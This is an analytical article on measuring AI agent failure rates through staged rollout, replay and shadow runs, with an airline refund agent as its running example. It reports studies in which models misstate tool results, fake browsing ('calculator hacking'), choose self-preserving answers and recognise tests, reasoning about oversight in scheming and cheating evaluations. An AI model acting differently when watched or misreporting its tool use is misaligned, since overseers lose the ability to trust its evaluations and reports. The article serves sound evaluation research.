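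Derek Jones (2025) criticized the assumption of a 100-car fleet in a mailing-list exchange in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He called the resulting 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and a fleet of that size would cover the 275 million miles in under six months. But that many cars would already be on sale, and their passengers would be the test subjects. Driverless taxis have produced their crash records in much the same way, while carrying passengers. A larger fleet shortens the time needed, but it is hard to see how all the miles could be driven before release.

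A company that supplies refund agents to a hundred airlines could likewise collect 30,000 cases in days. The resulting limit would apply to the group's average failure rate. One airline with an unusual booking system could have a far higher failure rate without raising that average much.

#### Where agents differ from aircraft

Most deployers can accept a failure rate far higher than one in a billion hours. For many office tasks, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 would be low enough, and verifying a rate like that is expensive but not impossible.

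Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but that engineers can test much faster than real time. Such systems can be tested to very high reliability. If inputs arrive once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of the million years. They set the exception aside because flight software receives ten or more inputs per second. An agent that handles a few hundred refunds a day is closer to the slow system, and in replay the airline can run thousands of old cases in parallel.

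They added that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. This is the airline's main obstacle. If a senior clerk needs five minutes per case, judging 30,000 cases takes 2,500 hours. A program can quickly check for some rare failures, such as a payee who doesn't match the original payer, and a long replay is well worth running for those. Even a long replay can't reproduce some things, such as the customer's reaction.

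### What prior confidence adds

Jones was answering Strigini, who had pointed out that everyone who develops a car takes many precautions, so it is unrealistic to treat miles driven without a failure as the only evidence. Bayesian inference can take both the precautions and the miles into account. The assessor states how likely various failure rates seemed before the test, then updates those probabilities with the results.

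A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify such detail. Assessors tend to choose a mathematically convenient curve for these probabilities, and the answer may then depend on the curve. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a limited claim, such as being 90% confident that the rate is below some figure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method then considers every set of prior probabilities compatible with the claim and uses the one that gives the worst result.

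Suppose the airline wants to be 95% confident that large errors occur in at most 1 case in 10,000. Before the test, it is 90% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in a million. The worst assumption compatible with this is that the rate is exactly 1 in a million with probability 90%, and just over 1 in 10,000 with probability 10%. The odds in favor of the lower rate start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply them by 2.1. About 7,500 cases without a large error are enough, because an agent with the lower rate would achieve this 99% of the time and one with the higher rate 47% of the time. Without its prior confidence, the airline would have needed 30,000 such cases.

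Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) report in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that the same reasoning reduces the miles required of driverless cars from 275 million to 69 million. Their calculation assumes 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target.

The reduction in cases depends almost entirely on the airline's prior confidence. An airline that starts with 50% confidence instead of 90% needs about 29,700 clean cases, almost as many as one with no prior opinion. Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million must essentially have believed so beforehand.

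So the airline has to justify its 90%. A benchmark score or a good record with last year's agent is a weak reason. A better one would be that the payment system can pay only the original payer, since engineers can inspect that rule without knowing anything about the agent. In general, strong prior confidence about an agent's worst failures seems easier to justify from the software around the agent than from the agent itself.

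Even then, the remaining doubt may matter more than the claim. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a safety argument that supports a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, with 90% confidence that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, the probability might be 1 in 100. The overall probability is 90% × 10^−7 + 10% × 10^−2, or about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of such arguments turning out wrong.

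### Growing confidence by stages

The infeasibility results are about proving a very low failure rate before release. A deployer who proceeds in stages needs only enough confidence that the next stage will go well. Bishop and colleagues build their case for cautious rollout on this difference. They ask how much further a car can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted level, rather than whether it is safe for its whole lifetime. They call this amount of further operation the confidence horizon. Each period without a mishap extends the horizon and so permits more operation, which may extend it again.

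Suppose the airline will accept a 5% chance of a large error in the next stage, and the agent has handled 1,000 cases without one. If the airline has no prior opinion, the formula from 1993 allows only 53 more cases. Now suppose the airline was 90% confident from the start that the agent cannot make a large error, and assumes the worst about the other 10%. The worst possibility is a failure rate low enough to have stayed hidden for 1,000 cases but high enough to show up soon afterwards. Even then, the horizon is about 3,100 cases. If those are also free of large errors, the total rises to 4,100, and the airline can roughly quadruple it again in the next stage.

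The difference between 53 and 3,100 is probably the most important thing to know about this argument. The mathematics is sound, but how fast confidence grows depends on what the deployer could justify believing at the outset. An initial confidence of 90% would not permit a single live case at a 5% risk limit, because the risk before any testing could be as high as 10%. The first clean cases therefore have to come from a stage where errors do no harm, such as replay or shadow mode.

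Bishop and colleagues also convert the horizon into calendar time, which shrinks when the fleet grows. The airline's 3,100 cases would last five years at 12 cases a week, but under three weeks at 1,200. A manager who sees three clean months at the 1% step and then moves straight to all eligible cases will use up the evidence in less than a day. (Three months at 12 cases a week is 156 cases.)

The method is presented as useful for the early phase of deployment. It won't establish within a few stages that an agent fails only once in 10 million cases, and it isn't claimed to.

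#### Why stages limit exposure without removing it

After n clean cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is at that limit, the next n cases will bring about three failures on average. The airline that moves from 1,000 clean cases to another 1,000 should therefore be prepared for about three failures. If it went straight to a full year of 62,400 eligible cases without further checks, it should be prepared for about 187.

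A staged rollout lets the airline stop after it discovers the first failure, but doesn't prevent that failure or any others that occur before the discovery. If the airline takes four weeks to discover a wrong payment, an agent with a 0.3% failure rate will make about 14 more in that time if it handles 1,200 cases a week, and most likely none if it handles 12.

This works well when the harm adds up over many failures, but badly when a single failure is disastrous. The deployer of the agent with the million-dollar error will lose the million at whichever stage the error happens. Lowering the agent's spending limit reduces that loss more than lengthening the stage does. If the payment system caps each payment at $200, the 1-in-10,000 error costs an average of 2 cents per case instead of $100, even though the agent fails just as often.

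Littlewood and Strigini describe the same approach in nuclear power. British guidance at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it with separate protection systems. But some agent failures have no natural cap. For example, a dollar limit can't contain the harm from an email that discloses customers' medical records.

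### Forecasting from near-failures

The bound counts every clean case the same, whether the agent was nowhere near failing or would have failed on the next attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to take into account how close each case came to failure. Since a language model's output is partly random, each request has some probability of producing the failure, even if it did not occur when evaluators tried the request. Evaluators can measure that probability by running the request many times, or in some cases compute it from the model's output probabilities.

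The method then extrapolates from the riskiest requests in the test set with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. The team gives each request a score of −log(−log p), where p is its probability of failure. It plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fits a straight line, and extends it to the number of requests expected in deployment.

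For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 refund requests have at least a 0.1% chance of making the agent pay the wrong person, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1% chance. If the trend follows a straight line, −log p shrinks by a third with each tenfold step. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 would then have at least a 4.6% chance, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about 13%. The airline would get these estimates from 1,000 requests, possibly without seeing any wrong payments on a first attempt.

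The team, mostly at Anthropic, tested its forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When it used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores. In a separate test, the team's method also did fairly well at predicting when a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question.

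A factor of ten is a wide margin for most purposes, but the zero-failure bound would have given no information about the worst request. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment requests from the same source and extended the forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

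They trace the problem partly to the shape of the curve, which may bend upwards beyond the test set, and partly to rare kinds of input. In one of their constructed experiments, especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contained none, the line fitted to it described only the ordinary attacks. A better way of fitting the line would not help if the ordinary prompts carry little information about the rare ones. For the airline, a rare input might be a booking that one person paid for and another cancelled after a divorce. If the test has no such booking, near-failures among other refunds may not reveal the danger.

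Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. The language models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters and the main tasks were artificial, so the method is still a research idea for developers, and an airline can't yet ask a supplier for it.

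A different technique makes failures more common during the test and then corrects for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights the results to fit the original. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 that a given request produces a harmful output. This covers rare harmful outputs from a known request, but the airline may worry more about requests it has never seen. The technique also requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

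### What breaks the bound

The 3/n rule depends on several assumptions, and real stages violate most of them. One is that neither the system nor its environment changes. Strigini grants that this is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because a claim that fails under ideal conditions will also fail under worse ones.

#### Independent cases

Suppose 1,000 refund requests come from passengers on 50 cancelled flights, and the agent treats everyone on a flight alike. The airline then has only 50 independent cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8% instead of 0.3%. Replaying one old request twenty times doesn't produce twenty independent cases either, since agents often fail the same task every time.

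Researchers who test agents sometimes allow for correlation between cases. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risky behaviour by workplace agents, derives many test cases from each of 76 source tasks. It calculates margins of error by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's cases together. A deployer can resample whole flights, customers or days in the same way. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for correlation in conservative Bayesian inference by adding a second unknown, the chance that one failure immediately follows another. Bishop and colleagues think that independence should be a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare. That may hold for miles of driving, but it is less convincing for an agent that reads the same faulty rule page in every case.

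#### An unchanged case mix

If 2% of the airline's 1,000 clean cases were bereavement claims, it has seen 20 of them, and their failure rate could be as high as 13.9%. The overall limit of 0.3% does not reflect this because such claims are rare, but the overall failure rate could exceed that limit after a major accident, when they become more common. Calculating a separate limit for each type of case is more informative, though each limit will be much weaker than the overall one. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-relevant machine learning, similarly estimates a separate failure probability for each situation.

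A gradual rollout can itself change the mix, because each new market or higher spending limit brings in cases that the earlier stages excluded.

#### An unchanged agent

Strictly, every change to the model, its instructions or its tools resets n to zero. This includes small repairs because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, a bad fix can add a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. If the airline used all 1,200 eligible cases a week, it would need 25 weeks to collect 30,000, so if it changed models twice a year, it would barely finish before having to start again.

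Discarding all earlier evidence seems excessive when a change is minor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that give some credit for evidence from before a change, provided the assessor has reason to be confident that the new version is an improvement. This confidence is hard to justify for agents, because a supplier's new model may be better on average but worse on bereavement claims.

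#### Every failure noticed

The n in the formula is the number of cases that someone checked. If the agent handled 8,000 refunds and clerks reviewed a random 400, then n is 400 and the limit is 0.75%. Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch 60% of them, as the clerks in the pilot did with the planted ones, a clean run of 1,000 reviewed cases gives a limit of 0.5% instead of 0.3%. If reviewers cannot recognise a failure at all, a clean run of any length sets no limit on how often it happens.

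#### One look at the gate

Suppose the airline requires 1,000 clean cases in a row. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing. If the team adjusts the instructions after each failure without lowering the failure rate, then starts counting again, the chance of passing at least once is 19% with four attempts and 40% with ten. A team that tests ten versions of an agent and picks one with a clean record has the same problem.

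An unreliable agent is more likely to pass a gate based on an error rate if the manager checks the rate repeatedly and stops at the first good result. Suppose the limit is 5% and the agent's true error rate is 7%. If the airline checks the rate once, after 400 cases, the agent has about a 7% chance of passing. If the manager checks after every 100 cases and ends the stage as soon as the rate is within the limit, the chance is at least 29%, because the agent has a 29% chance of passing at the first check alone. Error rates vary more in small samples, so an early check is more likely to show a rate within the limit by chance.

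The simplest remedy is to fix the number of cases and attempts in advance and make each attempt harder to pass. To keep the overall chance of passing a bad agent at 5% across four attempts, the airline can allow about 1.25% for each, which raises the requirement per attempt from 1,000 clean cases to 1,463. The airline can still check for trouble as often as it likes, because frequent checks distort the outcome only when a good result ends the test.

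## Agents judged before they act, in replay and shadow runs

Replay is the cheapest way to collect the thousands of cases that a strict gate requires, but the results are useful only if an agent behaves in replay as it will after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether replay predicts behavior after release at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They replayed old ChatGPT conversations through new models, forecast how often each model would misbehave, and checked the forecasts against real use. Most of the work concerns ordinary chat, but it is unusually informative about replay in general because it reports both the forecasts and the outcomes.

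### How OpenAI simulates a release

The method has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team fixes its list of behaviours and the grading instructions for each. The share of replies that show a behaviour becomes the forecast.
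5. After release, the team grades real conversations in the same way and compares the rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The team tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

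Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies both before and after release. If it missed half the cases of some behaviour each time, both measured rates would be half the true ones, and the forecast would still look accurate. The study therefore shows how well replay predicts the grader's later findings, and it depends on separate checks of the grader's accuracy.

The team left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. These probably account for much of the agent work.

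### Forecasts and outcomes

It is easiest to forecast whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Over three launches, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right for 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 and the usual test for 16. Among the 13 larger changes, the simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall by a third but which rose by two-thirds.

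For these comparisons, the team simulated both the old and new models, so a flaw that lowered both rates equally did not affect whether the rate appeared to rise or fall. For the same reason, an airline that replays an updated agent should also replay the current agent on the same cases, even if it already has the current agent's real results.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows 6 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

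| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

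In calculator hacking, an agent uses the browser tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched the web. The forecast was for this to become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the launches. But the simulation did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will behave like the last one. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and its overall score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two-thirds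 of the time.

That score gives most weight to common behaviours, and three behaviours largely determined it. The simulation gained a lot on invented tool results, lost about as much on fabricated facts, and also lost on calculator hacking.

The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a no-change forecast always misses by at least that factor in the first group, and nobody knows before release which categories will be in it. The simulation predicted that five behaviours would change by more than a factor of two. Three moved in the predicted direction, while fabricated facts and calculator hacking moved in the opposite direction.

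#### When the team made its forecasts

OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning the team filed them publicly before it knew the results. The team's earlier forecasts, filed on March 6 before the launch, did not clearly beat either the no-change forecast (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). After the launch, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new ones in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

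Williams and colleagues then found and corrected two data errors, although both corrections made their method look worse. The final comparison with the difficult prompts gives p = 0.047, but they say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they published all three rounds. The evidence that replay can forecast exact rates comes from one launch and is weak so far, but there is a better case for using it to predict large changes in direction.

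### Where the errors came from

A replay can give inaccurate results because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the test environment (the software, settings and tools around the model) differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. These conversations matched real use, so any remaining difference between the replay and real use had to come from the environment. To measure the effect of the conversations alone, they compared GPT-5.4's replies on its own conversations with its replies on GPT-5.2's conversations in the same environment.

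The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main fault was generating the replies with different software from what serves users, and has since fixed this.

This is good news for deployers, who can fix their test software but can't control what customers will ask. They can also find such a fault before a release. The airline can replay last month's requests through its current agent and compare the results with what the agent actually did. If replay doesn't reproduce a rate the airline already knows, it probably won't predict the next agent's rate correctly.

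The rates also depended on the conversations. They often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying the most recent conversations is probably better than replaying a large sample from several months.

The method also tests only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out the user's reaction. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That result may hold for chat, where a bad reply usually has no further effects, but not for an agent that makes a payment based on its own earlier mistake.

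#### How rare a behaviour replay can detect

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. A later audit of simulated replies found it, so OpenAI says the method would have caught it before that launch. The team knew of no other new kind of misbehaviour in the period, so this is the audit's only success, and it came in hindsight on a fairly common behaviour.

With about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the team expected its audit to find any new behaviour that occurs in at least 0.003% of replies, or 1 in 35,000. The zero-failure bound for that many conversations is lower, about 1 in 230,000, but the team did not count on its audit to notice a behaviour until it had appeared ten times. According to OpenAI's summary, the simulation can measure rates as low as 1 in 200,000 messages.

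A company with the traffic of ChatGPT can reach these floors in days. The airline, with 104,000 refund requests a year, would need nearly seven years to collect 700,000. Even OpenAI can't use the method for the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI recommends adversarial tests for such cases.

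### Whether the model can recognise a test

A trial of an agent is less trustworthy if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests in two main ways. They gave complete records to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also used another model to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for mentions of how someone would check or grade its work.

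| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |

When the team tried traditional tests, the classifier recognized each one at least 98.9% of the time, often from its format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. It labeled replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. It took 5% of real conversations for tests, but most of these came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments, so some of those judgments were understandable.

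In the tests for scheming and cheating, the monitoring model rated how much thoughts about oversight influenced GPT-5.2's behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 51 in the scheming tests and 73 in the cheating tests, compared with 0.08 in real conversations. An error rate from such a test may therefore be too low for real use if the model behaves better to satisfy the examiner, or too high if it exploits the scoring.

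These results favor replaying real requests over inventing customers, and a deployer has plenty of real requests. But the comparison in the table involved GPT-5.2 replaying its own chats, so it doesn't show that replay is always undetectable. A newer model may be better at spotting a replay, or may notice one without writing it down. The answers an agent gets from its tools also have to look real.

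### Replaying an agent that uses tools

Williams and colleagues tried to solve the tool problem with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex with GPT-5.4. A single coding job can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the files have usually moved on by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the very damage the test is supposed to predict. The team therefore had another language model make up the result of each tool call, and gave this simulator four aids:

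- the record of the original job, so that an identical call gets an identical answer, including any failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that need no outside connection
- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other jobs
- read-only access to network services, to see roughly what a call would have returned

To test the simulator, the team gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real run and a simulated run from the same starting point and asked it to pick the real one. Without any of the four aids, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time, so the simulations were easy to spot. With all four, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

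An airline could assemble similar aids from old case logs, a timestamped copy of its booking records, past responses from the payment system and read-only access to the fare rules. Building them for one refund agent would be expensive, and the timestamped copy is probably the part most deployers lack. Even OpenAI could use only jobs for which it had the full state of the code.

But a convincing simulation can still be wrong. If the simulator shows a ticket as refundable when the real system would have refused the refund, nothing alerts the judge to the error, and the test gives a misleading result. The first of these aids also works best when the new agent acts as the old one did, but the deployer most wants to know about the cases where it acts differently.

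The better evidence comes from GPT-5.4, which misbehaved at about the same rates in replays with simulated tools as it had in real coding work, though OpenAI describes the match as only just within the margin of error. OpenAI also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but it does not compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later record. It has therefore not yet shown that the method can predict an agent's behavior in advance.

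### Replaying public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute that anyone can use. WildChat is a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024, from users who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these chats and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real use.

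The rates estimated from public chats were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. Using these chats also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, although the original chats predate the behaviour. In the larger study, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations, so old public data was somewhat less accurate but still quite informative.

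In the six categories closest to agent work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is not surprising, since two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting. A public set of chats is therefore a poor way for anyone outside the company to check an agent that handles refunds. The airline's own recorded cases are likely to be far more useful than either WildChat or OpenAI's private data.

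### How much human review an agent needs

A replay can also test a rule for deciding which cases a person should check. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical-audit cases. In each case, the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returns one of four verdicts and its confidence as a percentage. The rule accepts verdicts whose confidence reaches a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

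The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer gets right. A system with mediocre accuracy can still do well if its confidence is low in the cases it gets wrong, because those cases go to the reviewer.

The rule applies after the agent has finished its work, so the team could try many thresholds on one set of saved runs. This would not work if a reviewer stepped in midway, because the agent would then act differently.

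The team picked each threshold on 375 cases and tested it, unchanged, on the other 375. A system qualified if its reliability was above the target even at the lower end of the margin of error. Because a threshold that just meets the target on the first set will often miss it on the second, the team aimed five points above the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds qualified with the extra five points, compared with 46% without them. This is a good reason to keep some replay cases back until the final test.

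#### Two similar scores

On the first 375 cases, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. With a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of the second set to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%, mainly because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. By the formula, about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

The exact gap depends on where the available thresholds happen to fall. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and its confidence was more informative, yet it needed human review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3. It used so few distinct confidence values that the nearest workable threshold was far too strict. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five distinct values and could qualify only by sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, 10.9%, and its estimated reliability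 of 76.2% was just above the target, but it failed because the lower end of its margin of error, 72.5%, was below the target.

#### A low target

Three of the systems had reached 75.7% without review, so they needed little help to meet a target of 76%, which allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person, which removes most of the reason for using an agent. A hospital that wanted 95% could not have reached it with any of the systems.

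Part of this depends on an assumption, because no clinician reviewed the cases in the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which also caps the reliability of the whole arrangement at 90%. They then calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still have qualified, which was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Reviewers may well do worse than 90% on the cases they would receive, since an agent tends to be unsure when a record is confusing.

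The study comes from Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services and benefits if customers decide that benchmark scores aren't enough. The method's arithmetic is still sound, and the paper discloses its assumptions. But the paper's headline comparison uses a target at which agents look much more useful than they do at a target nine points higher.

### Shadow runs of agents

Companies have published very few results from live shadow runs, in which an agent works on real cases but its outputs go unused. Guidance on how to do these runs is easier to find than error rates from them.

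*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow run of a program that checks an agent's output for plausible fabrications. This is close to shadow-testing an agent, but the agent itself was already in use. On the first day, the checker raised a false alarm over a star-rating field that about ten sources shared, and it would have repeated the alarm every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the checker then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm.

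The first day shows that shadow runs are good at exposing systematic faults before anyone depends on the system. The 26 quiet days are weaker evidence, because by the zero-failure bound the checker could still raise an alarm on about one day in nine. If no fabrications occurred in that time, those days also did not test whether the checker would catch one. The developers tested this offline, where the checker stopped all six faults and raised no false alarm in four other cases.

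#### Replays of business decisions

Two other studies used records from real business processes. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a company that records every decision of its outreach agent and replays the decisions through cheaper models. The agreement rates range from 72.7% to 91.3%, but they depend heavily on how the team calculated them. Before any training, the cheaper model agreed with 77.4% of the recorded decisions, excluding 203 cases where its output was malformed. Counting those as disagreements lowers the rate to about 59%. The test also covers only 880 of 1,604 cases because the other prompts were too long for the cheaper model, and long cases may well be harder.

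The team also had the original model repeat 150 of the decisions, since even that model doesn't always make the same decision twice. This check is useful in any replay. If the current agent repeats its own decision 90% of the time, an 88% agreement rate for its replacement is close to the best anyone could expect.

*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) trained a simulated agent on the first 80% of cases in a public log of a purchasing process and tested it on the last 20%. At one setting, the method predicted that the agent would be right on 67.5% of the steps it took alone, and it was right on 63.7%. Splitting the cases by date kept the agent from learning from cases that came after the ones in the test, which a random split would have allowed.

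#### Agreement as a gate

*AI Autonomy Coefficient* (2025) proposes a shadow-mode procedure in which a person decides each case without seeing the AI's decision. If the two decisions differ, the procedure labels the case as requiring a human. The system goes live if the decisions match in a large enough share of cases.

Hiding the AI's decision is good practice, but the gate counts agreement as correctness. In the airline's four weeks of shadow mode, the procedure would have labelled all 640 disagreements as requiring a clerk, including 230 where the agent's decision was acceptable. It would also have passed about 147 cases where the agent and clerk made the same mistake. These two faults nearly cancel out, so the score of 92% happens to be close to the agent's estimated reliability of 93%. If the clerks were careless, or the agent had learned to repeat their mistakes, the score could be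 far too high.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals have a longer record of publishing shadow runs, which they call silent trials. A model makes predictions about current patients, but their clinicians don't see the predictions. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends such trials to find out how a model performs in conditions that differ from its training, without affecting anyone's care. Most of these models only make a prediction, so a silent trial can test nearly everything they do.

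*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, it had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. In the silent trial, from August to December 2020, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than a coin toss, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

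The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, the new ones were PNGs, and the model had apparently become sensitive to the difference. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

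The team then retrained the model with the new data and ran a second silent trial, where its AUROC was 0.91. The model caught 97% of obstructed kidneys but also flagged 46% of unobstructed ones. The 97% comes from repeated scans of only 28 patients with an obstruction, so it is less certain than the total of 711 observations suggests.

As in OpenAI's replay, the largest error came from the software around the model. A replay of old images would not have revealed it, because they were all in the model's input format. An airline's agent could fail in the same way if its test records put the day first in dates while the live booking system puts the month first. A short shadow run would probably catch such a fault, because it affects many cases.

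#### What counts as the right answer

Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery. The surgeons did not see the predictions, so the model could not influence the outcome. But surgery is a clinical decision, so the trial partly measured how often the model agreed with surgeons.

Some predictions, unlike most refund decisions, can be checked against a more independent answer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a model that predicted how long children would stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model ran silently on 1,052 admissions over six months, and the hospital compared each prediction with the actual stay.

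#### A different case mix

Live patients may also differ from those in the records. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (2021) includes a silent run on 375 chest X-rays in May and June 2020. The patient deteriorated within four days in 10.1% of these cases, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test set.

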